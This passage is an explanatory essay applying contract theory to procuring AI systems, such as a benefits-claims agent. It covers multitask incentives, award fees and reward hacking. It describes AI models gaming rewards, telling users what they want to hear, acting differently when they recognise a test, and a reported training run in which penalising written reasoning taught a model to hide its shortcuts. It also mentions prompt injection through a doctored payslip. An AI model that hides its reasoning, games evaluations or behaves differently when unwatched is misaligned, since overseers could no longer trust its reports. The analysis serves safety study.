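# Writing contracts that reward safety properties which are hard to measure

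## What is the buyer paying for, and why is safety hard to write into a contract?

A contract for an AI system states what the seller must supply and what the buyer will pay. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such agreements, starts from a conflict of interest. The buyer benefits from good work, but the seller bears the cost of doing it. (Economists call the buyer the principal and the seller the agent, a usage unrelated to AI agents.) The usual remedy is to tie pay to a performance measure, such as a test score or the number of tasks completed. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on the Nobel prize for the economists Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains that for this to work, the two sides must be able to write a detailed enough contract beforehand and to measure and verify performance afterwards. Buyers cannot yet do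 either well for much of what makes an AI system safe.

### Who buys, and what they want

Most organisations cannot train and run a high-quality model themselves, so they rent one from an outside provider, typically through a contract that renews automatically or an interface that charges by use (*Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, 2026). *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports that public institutions have also shifted markedly from building their own systems to using ones supplied by vendors, under purchasing rules first designed for goods and basic services. Some AI features bypass even those rules because they arrive through a subscription, a donation or a purchase too small to trigger a review.

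Funders of safety work are buyers too. When a foundation or government institute pays a laboratory to find a better way of testing models, neither side can yet describe what the laboratory will deliver. The Academy uses research as its standard example of a purchase where paying for performance may be of little use.

All these buyers want the system itself to be aligned and robust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives a common definition of alignment as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice the field works with "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". That wording leaves open whose intentions count. A vendor may intend its system to be quick and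 agreeable while an agency intends it to be careful, and a clause that only requires an "aligned" system does little to resolve the difference.

Robustness means a system keeps behaving as intended across a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail. Assurance is the wider process of finding out whether a system performs as expected.

### The claims contract

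Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as produce text, to handle claims. The agent reads applications, checks documents, asks claimants for missing papers and proposes a decision. Human reviewers look over some of its cases. The agency pays $10 million a year and can make $1 million of that depend on performance. The agency can count how many claims are closed correctly.

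The agency cannot directly see whether the system resists manipulation or whether it misleads the reviewers. A claimant might hide an instruction to approve the claim inside an uploaded payslip, an attack known as prompt injection. The system might also leave out the one document that contradicts the conclusion of its case summary. Reviewers are a weaker check than they appear. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) warns that AI outputs may in effect determine decisions and reduce people to passive verifiers.

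The agency also cannot see whether the system behaves differently when nobody is watching. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment.

### Hidden effort

The seller can put more or less effort into these properties. It can pay people to attack the system, retrain it after each failure, and compare its summaries with the underlying files. All of this work costs the seller money, and the agency sees hardly any of the work being done. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard.

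In the Academy's version of the model, the seller puts in effort *a* at a cost of *c*(*a*). The buyer's benefit is π = *b*(*a*) + ε, where ε is luck that averages to zero. If *t* is the payment, the buyer's expected gain is *b*(*a*) − E(*t*). The seller's is E(*t*) − *c*(*a*) − ½*r*·Var(*t*), where *r* measures how much the seller dislikes risk. If a contract could specify *a*, the buyer would require the effort that maximizes *b*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) and bear all the risk itself.

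Because the buyer can't observe effort, pay has to depend on π. A simple rule is *t* = *s* + βπ, a fixed sum plus a share of the benefit. The share β is the incentive strength, or how much pay changes when measured performance changes by one unit. The seller works up to the point where β*b*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*), so a larger β produces more effort. A larger β also exposes the seller to more risk from luck. That risk costs the seller ½*r*β²σ², where σ² is the variance of ε, and the seller will want a higher price for bearing it.

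A risk-neutral seller with enough money could take β = 1. It would pay the buyer a fixed fee and keep the whole benefit, so it would have every reason to choose the best effort. The benefits agency cannot use this arrangement because treating claimants correctly produces no income that it could hand over. A bigger obstacle is that the textbook model assumes both sides and a court can observe the benefit, π, even though effort is hidden. In the claims contract, much of the benefit is hidden too.

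*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* points out that a user of an AI service who gets a poor result cannot tell bad luck from deliberate degradation by the provider. A vendor that quietly sent the easier-looking claims to a cheaper model would produce much the same record as one that had a bad month. The vendor may also have known of a weakness before it signed. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) distinguish such hidden facts about the seller from hidden action. The distinction matters in practice because a payment rule that rewards later effort does not by itself reveal a defect the seller already knows about.

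The seller may also not know what it is selling. It trains a system to process the claims, usually with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats the reward function as a kind of contract between designer and machine, and argues that it goes wrong for many of the same reasons that contracts do. In the paper's example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets and never finish the race. A seller can therefore work diligently and still deliver a system with faults it does not know about, so paying for the seller's effort does not guarantee safety.

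### Four reasons a property resists contract

Lawyers and economists give many reasons why contracts leave things out. For AI safety, it helps to distinguish four of them, because a clause that addresses one may do nothing about another.

A safety property may be unobservable. A model's behaviour when unwatched is close to a pure case, since watching the model changes the condition. Casper and Mindermann call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is under test and may hide its abilities or its misalignment. Until such evaluations exist, no fee formula can help, because there is nothing to put into it. The buyer needs a new signal. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, which the Academy recounts, a signal belongs in the payment rule exactly when it carries information about the seller's effort that the existing measures lack. An audit of the vendor's training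 records could add such information, but a second count of closed claims probably would not.

Other properties are observable but not verifiable: the people involved can see them but cannot prove them to a court or arbitrator. After six months the agency's reviewers may all have noticed that the system's summaries play down awkward evidence, but the vendor can reply that a summary has to leave something out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this problem partly to hidden information and partly to language, since some conduct is hard to describe unambiguously. They note that complicated terms also raise the cost of evidence and the chance of court error. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, suspects that a similar distrust of outside judges helps explain why the patent system persists. A prize equal to an invention's social value would be more efficient, but whoever judged that value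 might be incompetent, uninterested or in league with one side. Buyers who cannot go to court can still use discretion, or rely on a relational contract, a promise that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they value future business.

Some failures are easy to see and prove but too rare to measure by counting. Suppose a careless vendor's system suffers a large, successful manipulation once every five years on average, and a careful vendor's once every twenty. The careless vendor still has an 82% chance of a clean first year, against 95% for the careful one. If the agency pays its whole $1 million only after a clean year, care raises the vendor's expected pay by about $132,000. In the model of Dütting and colleagues, the seller picks whichever action leaves the largest expected payment after costs, so if care costs $500,000 a year, this vendor will not take it. The bonus would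 have to reach roughly $3.8 million to make care worthwhile for the vendor. These rates are invented, and the example makes the scheme look better than it would be in practice by assuming that every manipulation is discovered.

Finally, a situation may arise that nobody foresaw. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the parties cannot say beforehand which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver ashy coal. The agency's contract might cover hidden text in documents but not claimants who send their own AI agents to argue with the agency's. Such a contract is incomplete because it does not specify what happens in some situations that matter. The party entitled to decide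 what the contract leaves open holds the residual control right. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that gaps are unavoidable for AI because the range of possible situations and outputs is too large for anyone to specify the right response to each.

Tirole doubts that lack of foresight does as much damage as people assume. He imagines a research unit that may produce an innovation worth *V* to a buyer, though neither side can describe it in advance. They can still sign a contract under which the research unit later describes a technique, and the buyer either accepts it at an agreed price or refuses and pays nothing. If they can also commit never to renegotiate, this contract works as well as one that described the innovation in full. But if they can reopen the deal, the buyer can pretend to be disappointed and bargain, and the research unit can no longer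 count on more than *V*/2.

The argument is sound, but it requires the buyer to recognise a useful innovation on delivery. A funder can recognise a faster algorithm, but an agency mostly cannot tell whether a claims system is manipulation-proof. For safety properties, then, the deeper problem looks to be that the buyer cannot observe what it has received, and lack of foresight makes this worse.

### What each type of contract makes pay depend on

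Government purchasing has a standard vocabulary for payment terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the US government recently rewrote as the *FAR Overhaul*, contains the American version.

| Contract type | What pay depends on | What the buyer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Delivery of the specified work, whatever it cost the seller | Specify the work and recognise it on delivery |
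| Cost-reimbursement | The seller's allowable costs, usually plus a fee | Audit the spending |
| Incentive fee | A formula agreed in advance that compares results with targets | Verify a measure |
| Award fee | The judgement of the buyer's officials | Observe and judge performance |
| Performance-based | Results, with the method left to the seller | Define the outcome and set standards for it |

A contract can combine these types. A fixed-price contract can carry an award fee, and a performance-based contract can use several ways of paying, because "performance-based" refers to how the contract states the work. Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul* tells agencies to prefer firm fixed prices and to describe the outcome they require rather than how the seller should achieve it, with measurable standards as far as practicable. This is sensible for closing claims but awkward for resistance to manipulation,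 where the method may be the only part that anyone can inspect.

Under a fixed-price contract, the seller keeps whatever it does not spend, including money saved by skipping safety testing when nobody would notice. Cost-reimbursement contracts remove this temptation because the buyer pays for the testing, but they create a temptation to overspend. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024), which examined US defence contracts, explains that such contracts give a seller little or no incentive to limit costs, and that the government pays allowable costs even if the seller has not finished the work when the term ends. An auditor can confirm that a vendor spent 4,000 hours attacking its own system, but that does not show whether the testing was any good.

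American agencies now have less freedom to choose a contract type. A revision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that took effect on July 15, 2026 makes fixed prices the default, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). At most civilian agencies, the agency's head must now approve any other type of contract worth $10 million or more, a threshold the claims contract would reach in its first year. The revision also rules out cost reimbursement for commercial products and services. Fixed-price contracts with a fee that depends only on factors other than cost don't need this approval, and the National Law Review expects agencies to use more of them. Purchasing standards specific to AI, which add to these rules, are still being developed, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) considers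 common safety and reliability metrics essential to making them work.

So the natural form for the claims contract is a fixed price of $9 million plus a fee of up to $1 million. The agency could make that an incentive fee, paying a set amount for each correctly closed claim above a target. A court could enforce the fee and both sides could predict it. But it would also risk the multitask problem, in which paying for one task draws effort away from others that nobody measures. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives the example of teachers who earn more for high test scores and neglect creativity.

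The agency could instead make the million an award fee. The *FAR Overhaul* permits award fees on fixed-price contracts where performance "cannot be measured objectively", and it leaves the amount and the method of deciding it to the government's sole discretion. Reviewers' suspicions about those summaries could then lower the vendor's fee without anyone having to prove them in court. Officials can misuse or waste that discretion. The full title of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, refers to billions in fees paid "regardless of acquisition outcomes". Even careful officials can only judge what they see, so a system that behaves well whenever a reviewer is looking would earn the full million even if it behaved badly at other times.

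## Why can paying for measured performance reduce unmeasured safety?

If the benefits agency pays its vendor a fee for each correctly closed claim, the vendor earns more when its engineers make the system quicker and more accurate, but not when they spend time making it harder to manipulate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) found in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that the right amount for a buyer to pay for one task depends on every other task that competes for the seller's time, including tasks nobody can measure. Sometimes that amount is zero, even when the buyer can measure the task perfectly.

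### From efforts to pay

The seller chooses a list of efforts, *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), one for each task. (From here on, *t* stands for effort; in the single-task model above it stood for payment.) These efforts cost the seller *C*(*t*) and bring the buyer an expected benefit of *B*(*t*). The buyer cannot see the efforts and may not see the benefit either. It sees signals:

*x* = μ(*t*) + ε

Here μ(*t*) is the average reading that the efforts produce, and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each signal, so the signal for a task that nobody can measure has infinite variance.

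Pay is linear in the signals, *w* = αᵀ*x* + *s*, where each α is the incentive strength on one measure and *s* is a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in earlier work that a linear rule is best for a seller who works continuously and can watch its results accumulate. A bonus that jumps at a threshold would give a seller who was far ahead or far behind a reason to ease off. They think the model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

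After a deduction for risk, the seller expects to gain αᵀμ(*t*) + *s* − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*αᵀΣα, where *r* again measures its dislike of risk. The buyer expects *B*(*t*) − αᵀμ(*t*) − *s*. When we add the two together, the payments cancel:

joint surplus = *B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*αᵀΣα

The fixed sum only divides this surplus, so both sides want whichever contract makes it largest.

The seller, though, picks its efforts to suit itself. Suppose each signal is simply effort plus noise. The seller then works on each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so αᵢ = *C*ᵢ(*t*), where *C*ᵢ is the marginal cost of task *i*. This holds as long as every task gets some effort. Putting it into the joint surplus and setting the derivatives to zero gives *B*′ − α − *r*[*C*ᵢⱼ]Σα = 0. *B*′ lists the marginal benefits, and the matrix [*C*ᵢⱼ] records how much a little more work on task *j* raises the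 marginal cost of task *i*. Rearranging gives their equation (5):

α = (*I* + *r*[*C*ᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹*B*′

If the tasks don't affect each other's costs and the noise in each signal is independent, this splits into a separate formula for each task, αᵢ = *B*ᵢ/(1 + *r*σᵢ²*C*ᵢᵢ). Each is the standard single-task formula, in which incentives are weaker when the measure is noisier.

The interesting case has one task that the buyer can measure and one that it can't. Let *t*₁ be work on closing claims and *t*₂ be work on safety. Safety earns no bonus, so the vendor does it only up to the point where its marginal cost is zero. One more unit of *t*₁ raises that marginal cost by *C*₁₂, and the vendor gets back to zero by cutting *t*₂ by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. So the agency gains *B*₁ from the extra claims work and loses *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ in safety. The net gain is the numerator of equation (7):

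α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

The denominator accounts for risk. When *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the vendor's effort, and the best rate falls. It can fall below zero, meaning the agency would charge the vendor for each claim it closes. But a vendor can usually close fewer claims without losing anything, so in practice the agency would stop at zero.

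### A calculation with two tasks

Suppose the vendor's cost is

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *g*·*t*₁*t*₂ − (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

The last term stands for work the vendor does without a bonus, perhaps because its engineers take pride in it or because other customers care. The number *g* sets how strongly the tasks compete. A unit of measured output is worth 1 to the agency, and a unit of safety is worth 2. There is no risk cost.

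With *g* = 0.5, the vendor chooses efforts that satisfy *t*₁ + 0.5*t*₂ − 1 = α₁ and *t*₂ + 0.5*t*₁ − 1 = 0. The table shows the results at three bonus rates. Its last row shows what the agency could achieve if it could also measure safety and pay the full value of each task.

| Bonus rate | Measured effort | Safety effort | Buyer's benefit | Seller's cost | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
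| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 for output, 2 for safety | 0.67 | 2.67 | 6.00 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

A negative cost means that the vendor gets more out of the work than it puts in. The agency's benefit is 2 in each of the first three rows. Raising the bonus rate from 0 to 1 adds 1.33 units of measured effort but removes 0.67 units of safety effort, and each unit of safety effort is worth twice as much as a unit of measured effort. The agency therefore gains nothing from the bonus, even though the vendor works harder. Equation (7) gives the same result, because 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. A more accurate count of closed claims would not change this.

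The best rate of zero depends on the numbers chosen. It would be 0.5 if safety were worth only 1 per unit, and the formula would give −0.5 if safety were worth 3.

The sign of *g* matters even more. Work on reading documents properly might help a system both to close claims correctly and to notice text that a claimant has hidden in the documents. With *g* = −0.5, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the best rate rises to 2. This is double what the measured output is worth on its own, because the bonus also raises safety effort. Safety effort rises from 2 at a zero rate to 3.33, and the joint surplus rises from 8 to 10.67.

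To decide whether to pay per claim, an agency needs to know how its vendor's effort on one task affects the cost of effort on the other. How the two tasks combine to benefit the agency matters less than one might expect, because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, equation (5) includes the interactions between tasks in the cost function *C* but not those in the benefit function *B*.

### When any bonus at all is a mistake

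Proposition 1 of "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" gives conditions under which the best contract pays a fixed fee with no performance component. The seller divides time between two tasks. How burdensome the seller finds the work depends only on the total time, so an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. The seller works willingly up to some total, say 40 hours, and finds any work beyond that a burden. The buyer can measure only one of the tasks, and the whole job is worth nothing without the other.

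The proof compares a zero bonus with the alternatives. With no bonus, the seller works 40 hours and doesn't care how it divides them, so it follows the buyer's instructions. The buyer gets a useful job at the lowest possible cost.

With any positive bonus, however small, each hour the seller spends on the unmeasured task forfeits the pay for an hour on the measured one. The seller therefore moves all its time to the measured task, and the job becomes worthless. With a negative bonus, the seller abandons the measured task and spends fewer than 40 hours on the unmeasured one. The buyer could have done better by paying no bonus and asking for all 40 hours on the unmeasured task. The argument doesn't depend on *r*, so the result holds even for a risk-neutral seller.

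Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why few homeowners offer remodelling contractors a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable. Commercial builders often do work under such clauses. They suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can reward speed without losing workmanship. They acknowledge that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void a deadline anyway.

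The proposition holds even without risk aversion, which is useful because many AI vendors are large companies and the evidence for the risk part of the theory is mixed. The theory predicts weaker performance pay where luck plays a larger part, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds the evidence for that prediction disappointing.

The assumption that the unmeasured task is essential is harder to accept for the claims contract. A system that sometimes plays down an awkward document is still worth something, although one that strangers can steer into approving payments might be worth nothing or less. The proposition also implies that safety collapses as soon as the contract pays any bonus, because it treats all hours as interchangeable. In the two-task calculation, safety declines gradually, which seems closer to how a company with several teams would respond.

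### Judging a measure by what moves it

In the economist George Baker's model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the buyer pays based on an imperfect proxy for the seller's contribution. The seller then puts effort into the wrong things, and the best incentives are weaker than standard theory would suggest.

Let *b* = (1, 2) be what a unit of each effort is worth to the agency, as before, and let *m* be how much a unit of each effort moves the measure. For simplicity, assume the vendor's cost is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂², with no willing effort and no competition between the tasks. At pay rate α, the vendor chooses *t* = α*m*, and the best rate is α = *b*·*m*/|*m*|². At that rate, the contract achieves cos²θ of the surplus of a perfect contract, where θ is the angle between *b* and *m*.

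A count of closed claims responds only to the first kind of effort, so *m* = (1, 0) and the share is 20%. If the agency could instead buy an audit score that responds equally to both kinds, with *m* = (1, 1), the share would be 90%. Even if the score were so noisy that the cost of risk halved the share to 45%, it would still beat a perfectly precise count. In this example, a measure's precision matters less to the buyer than whether it responds to both kinds of effort.

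A correlation between the measure and the buyer's benefit can also be misleading. In a month of simple applications, the system closes more claims and wrongs fewer claimants. The number of closed claims and the agency's true benefit would then rise together in the records, even though the vendor's safety work had no effect on the number closed. For a contract, the measure should respond to the seller's efforts in the same proportions as the benefit does.

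The same geometry covers gaming. Suppose the vendor can drill its system on old audit cases, which raises the score by 2 per unit of effort and does nothing for the agency. The value vector becomes (1, 2, 0) and the measure vector (1, 1, 2). The contract's share of the possible surplus drops from 90% to 30%, and the best rate drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave geography students answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating. (A later section takes up the field evidence on gaming.)

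### Would the vendor do any safety work unasked?

The case for a fixed fee assumes that the seller will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Most single-task models assume that nobody works without a bonus, which matters little when there is only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that with several tasks, this assumption can change which contract is best.

In the two-task calculation, the willing-effort term −(*t*₁ + *t*₂) can be generalized to −*k*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), where *k* measures how much the vendor gets out of its first unit of work on either task. At *k* = 1, a fixed fee is better than paying the full rate of 1 for measured output, with a surplus of 2.67 against 2. At *k* = 0, the vendor does nothing for a fixed fee, so the agency should pay the full rate and accept that it will get no safety work, for a surplus of 0.5. The two contracts are equally good at *k* ≈ 0.46.

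So a fixed fee protects safety only if the vendor would do some safety work without a bonus for it. A vendor with a reputation to lose, or with engineers who would be ashamed of a system that falls for a doctored payslip, may be well above the threshold, while a reseller that wraps someone else's model and expects to be gone in two years may be below it. The agency can get some evidence of this before signing, for instance by asking what adversarial testing the vendor already does for customers who pay no bonus for it.

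An agency also needs to find out whether the tasks compete. They compete when the same engineers and computers serve both, or when a safeguard, such as an extra check on each document, slows the system down. They may help each other when the vendor improves its records of what the system does, because better records help find any kind of fault. Most vendors will have some of both effects, and *g* is hard to estimate from outside. If an agency guesses that *g* = −0.5 and sets a rate of 2, but *g* is actually 0.5, the vendor will put no effort into safety.

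### What a buyer can change besides the fee

Weakening the incentive on what the buyer can measure restores safety effort only to the level the seller would choose anyway. In the table above, removing the bonus restores it to 0.67, while the ideal is 2.67. The buyer can also recreate the incentive by accident. If the agency pays a flat fee but renews the contract only when the number of closed claims is high, renewal still acts as a bonus for closing claims, and probably a large one.

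A buyer can also limit what else the seller does. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who can forbid a side activity but can't easily ration it. For example, an office can ban personal phone calls more easily than it can hold them to 2% of the day. The worker puts time into the side activity until its marginal return falls to the bonus rate on the main job. The employer should allow the activity only if its average return at that point exceeds the value of the same time on the main job.

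Suppose an hour of the vendor's time is worth 1 to the agency. The vendor also has a side project whose marginal return starts at 1.2 per hour and falls by 1 with each further hour. At a bonus rate of 0.9, the vendor spends 0.3 hours on the project and earns 0.315 from it, more than the 0.3 the agency loses. At a rate of 0.5, the vendor spends 0.7 hours and earns 0.595, less than the 0.7 the agency loses. The agency should therefore forbid the project if the bonus rate is below 0.8.

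Jobs with strong incentives therefore come with more freedom and fewer rules than jobs with weak ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on whether electronics firms employed their salespeople or used independent representatives. The best predictor of an employed sales force was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. That fits the theory if firms can restrict employees' other activities more easily than those of independent representatives. It also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's second explanation, which is based on who owns the customers' goodwill.

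An agency that chooses a flat fee for the claims contract should therefore include more prohibitions. It might forbid the vendor to swap in a cheaper model without approval, or to reassign the security team to another client mid-contract. The agency can enforce such clauses without measuring safety, though someone has to notice a breach.

The third remedy is to split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers does best by giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest. The first worker gets strong incentives and works harder, while the second gets weak incentives. The workers share no tasks, because it costs more to put two people's pay at risk over the same noisy measure than to put one person's at risk.

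Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that this model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", partly because making a thing can't always be separated from making it well. The warning applies strongly to AI. The agency could pay a separate firm a flat fee to attack the claims system and report what it finds. If the vendor had to fix what the testers reported, the agency could then pay it a stronger bonus for closed claims than would otherwise be safe. But the vendor's own engineers, who earn that bonus, would still have to train the model to resist attacks. Splitting the contract therefore separates finding faults from the rest of the work much better than it separates preventing them.

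### The same problem inside training

A vendor training an AI system is in the same position toward the system as the agency is toward the vendor. It rewards the behavior it can score and hopes the system will also do what it can't score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to this relationship. Reward hacking is a form of gaming in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

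The argument rests on five axioms. The first four are that the quality of an output has *N* dimensions, where *N* is at least two; that any evaluation covers only *K* of them, where *K* is less than *N*; that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation; and that the system's resources are finite. The fifth, needed only for tool-using systems, is that tools used in combination create new dimensions of quality.

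They then describe the system as if it maximized a mixture of two things: the reward, with weight λ, and its designer's real aims, with weight 1 − λ. If the designer values quality *i* at *w*ᵢ and the evaluation rewards it at *r*ᵢ, the distortion index is

*D*ᵢ = λ*r*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ + (1 − λ) for a measured quality, and *D*ᵢ = 1 − λ for an unmeasured one.

Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index. Because the budget is fixed, the system shifts effort away from them and gives them less than the designer would want. This part of the proof holds. It resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of interchangeable hours, where the willing effort here comes from whatever the system has absorbed of its designer's aims.

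In this example, λ = 0.6 and the designer values three qualities of a claims system equally, at 1 each. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal is to spend a third of the effort on each.

| Quality | Reward weight | Distortion index | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Resistance to manipulation | none | 0.4 | 5% |

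Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one, so training rewards pleasing the user too much. They argue that a developer can calculate the index before deployment because it can inspect its own reward model, the program that scores the system's outputs during training. Employers can't similarly inspect the forces acting on a human worker.

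The index is less informative than they suggest. A measured quality with an index above 1 can get too little effort, although they state that it gets too much. If the reward weight on accuracy in the table rises to 1.2, its index becomes 1.12, but the system still gives accuracy just under 32% of its effort, less than the ideal third, because the incentive for speed is stronger. The index also gives every unmeasured quality the same value, so a buyer can't use it to tell whether honesty or resistance to manipulation is in more danger. And estimating λ requires comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation, which becomes difficult when a system can recognise a test.

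Wang and Huang make their boldest claim about systems that use tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools produce at least 5,050. A developer that can run three checks per tool covers 55% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 6% with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage tends to zero as the number of tools grows, unless evaluation budgets grow with the square of that number, and that reward hacking therefore gets worse without limit.

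The falling coverage is largely built into the assumptions. One of them is quadratic growth, which counts a trivial interaction between two tools the same as a dangerous one, but a sensible developer would check the dangerous ones first.

Falling coverage doesn't necessarily make hacking ever worse. Suppose λ stays at 0.6, all qualities are equally valuable, and each measured one has a reward weight of 2. With three checks per tool, the system loses 13% of the attainable value with 10 tools, 14% with 100, and less than 3% with 1,000. As coverage falls, the reward draws effort towards a smaller share of the qualities. With nothing measured, the system would divide its effort as the designer wants, as it does under a fixed fee. Hacking could still get worse under the further assumption that the developer puts more and more weight on the few checks it has.

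In Baker's geometry, a single overall score for everything the system does would line up perfectly with *b* and cause no distortion if it rose with every quality in proportion to its value. Wang and Huang are therefore wrong to reject such a score on the grounds that one number gives the system only one dimension of feedback and leaves all the others uncontrolled. Real overall scores cause distortion because the evaluator can't see some of the qualities, and splitting the score into more numbers wouldn't make them visible.

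The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes testing whether the qualities left out of a model's evaluation decline when the same model is given more tools. Other researchers have begun to measure training pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal method for calculating which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning (training by reward), and tests it on several models and training set-ups.

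Each tool added to the claims agent creates combinations that nobody has tested. The agency can limit which tools the agent may combine, which is another form of the ban on side activities.

### When a penalty spoils the measure

Wang and Huang also conjecture, but do not prove, that a sufficiently capable system will put some of its effort into making its own outputs harder to evaluate. However, training has damaged a measure in one recorded case, and this did not require an exceptionally capable system.

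*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. To estimate the effect of penalising the written reasoning itself during training, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the results, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

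Over the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, since models may take more shortcuts as training goes on even without a penalty on their reasoning. It was also a single small run.

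In Baker's terms, either taking fewer shortcuts or writing about them less could improve the measure. Only the first was worth anything to Google, but the training produced the second. Besides wasting effort, the training damaged a fairly good source of information. The reasoning had revealed almost nine in ten shortcuts beforehand, but it revealed fewer than two in three by the end. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when training penalises only the violations a monitor detects, it can favour systems that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around.

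A contract can create the same pressure. If the agency cut the vendor's fee each time the claims system recorded a shortcut in its logs, the vendor's cheapest response might be to train the system to stop recording them.

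## What happened when governments paid fees for judged performance?

An award fee lets a buyer pay for qualities that its officials can notice but can't put into a formula. For example, if the vendor's system records fewer shortcuts, officials can ask whether it really takes fewer before rewarding the improvement. US agencies have relied on this kind of judgement for decades. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2008, they spent over $300 billion on contracts that included award fees, 14% of all their procurement spending, according to GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009). Auditors repeatedly found that officials gave contractors most of the available fees.

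### From fee pool to payment

The contract sets aside a sum, the fee pool, and divides it among evaluation periods, typically six months long. An award-fee plan lists the criteria, such as technical quality, timeliness and cost management. Officials can change the criteria and their weights from one period to the next, so the buyer can redirect the seller's attention as problems appear.

According to GAO's 2005 report on the US Defense Department, officials who have watched the work report on it at the end of each evaluation period, and programme staff compile the reports for an evaluation board. The contractor may submit an assessment of its own performance and brief the board. The board recommends a rating to a fee-determining official, usually someone from outside the programme, who makes an initial decision. The contractor can appeal, but only to the same official, whose next decision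 is final. At the time of the report, that official could also move unearned fee into a later period and give the contractor another chance to earn it, a practice called rollover.

Each rating corresponds to a share of the pool. The table shows what the claims vendor would receive under the federal scale that the DoD Inspector General applied in its 2024 audit, if the agency split its $1 million pool equally between two half-year periods.

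| Rating | Share of the pool | Fee for one half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | $455,000–$500,000 |
| Very good | 76–90% | $380,000–$450,000 |
| Good | 51–75% | $255,000–$375,000 |
| Satisfactory | Up to 50% | Up to $250,000 |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Nothing |

### What GAO found in 2005

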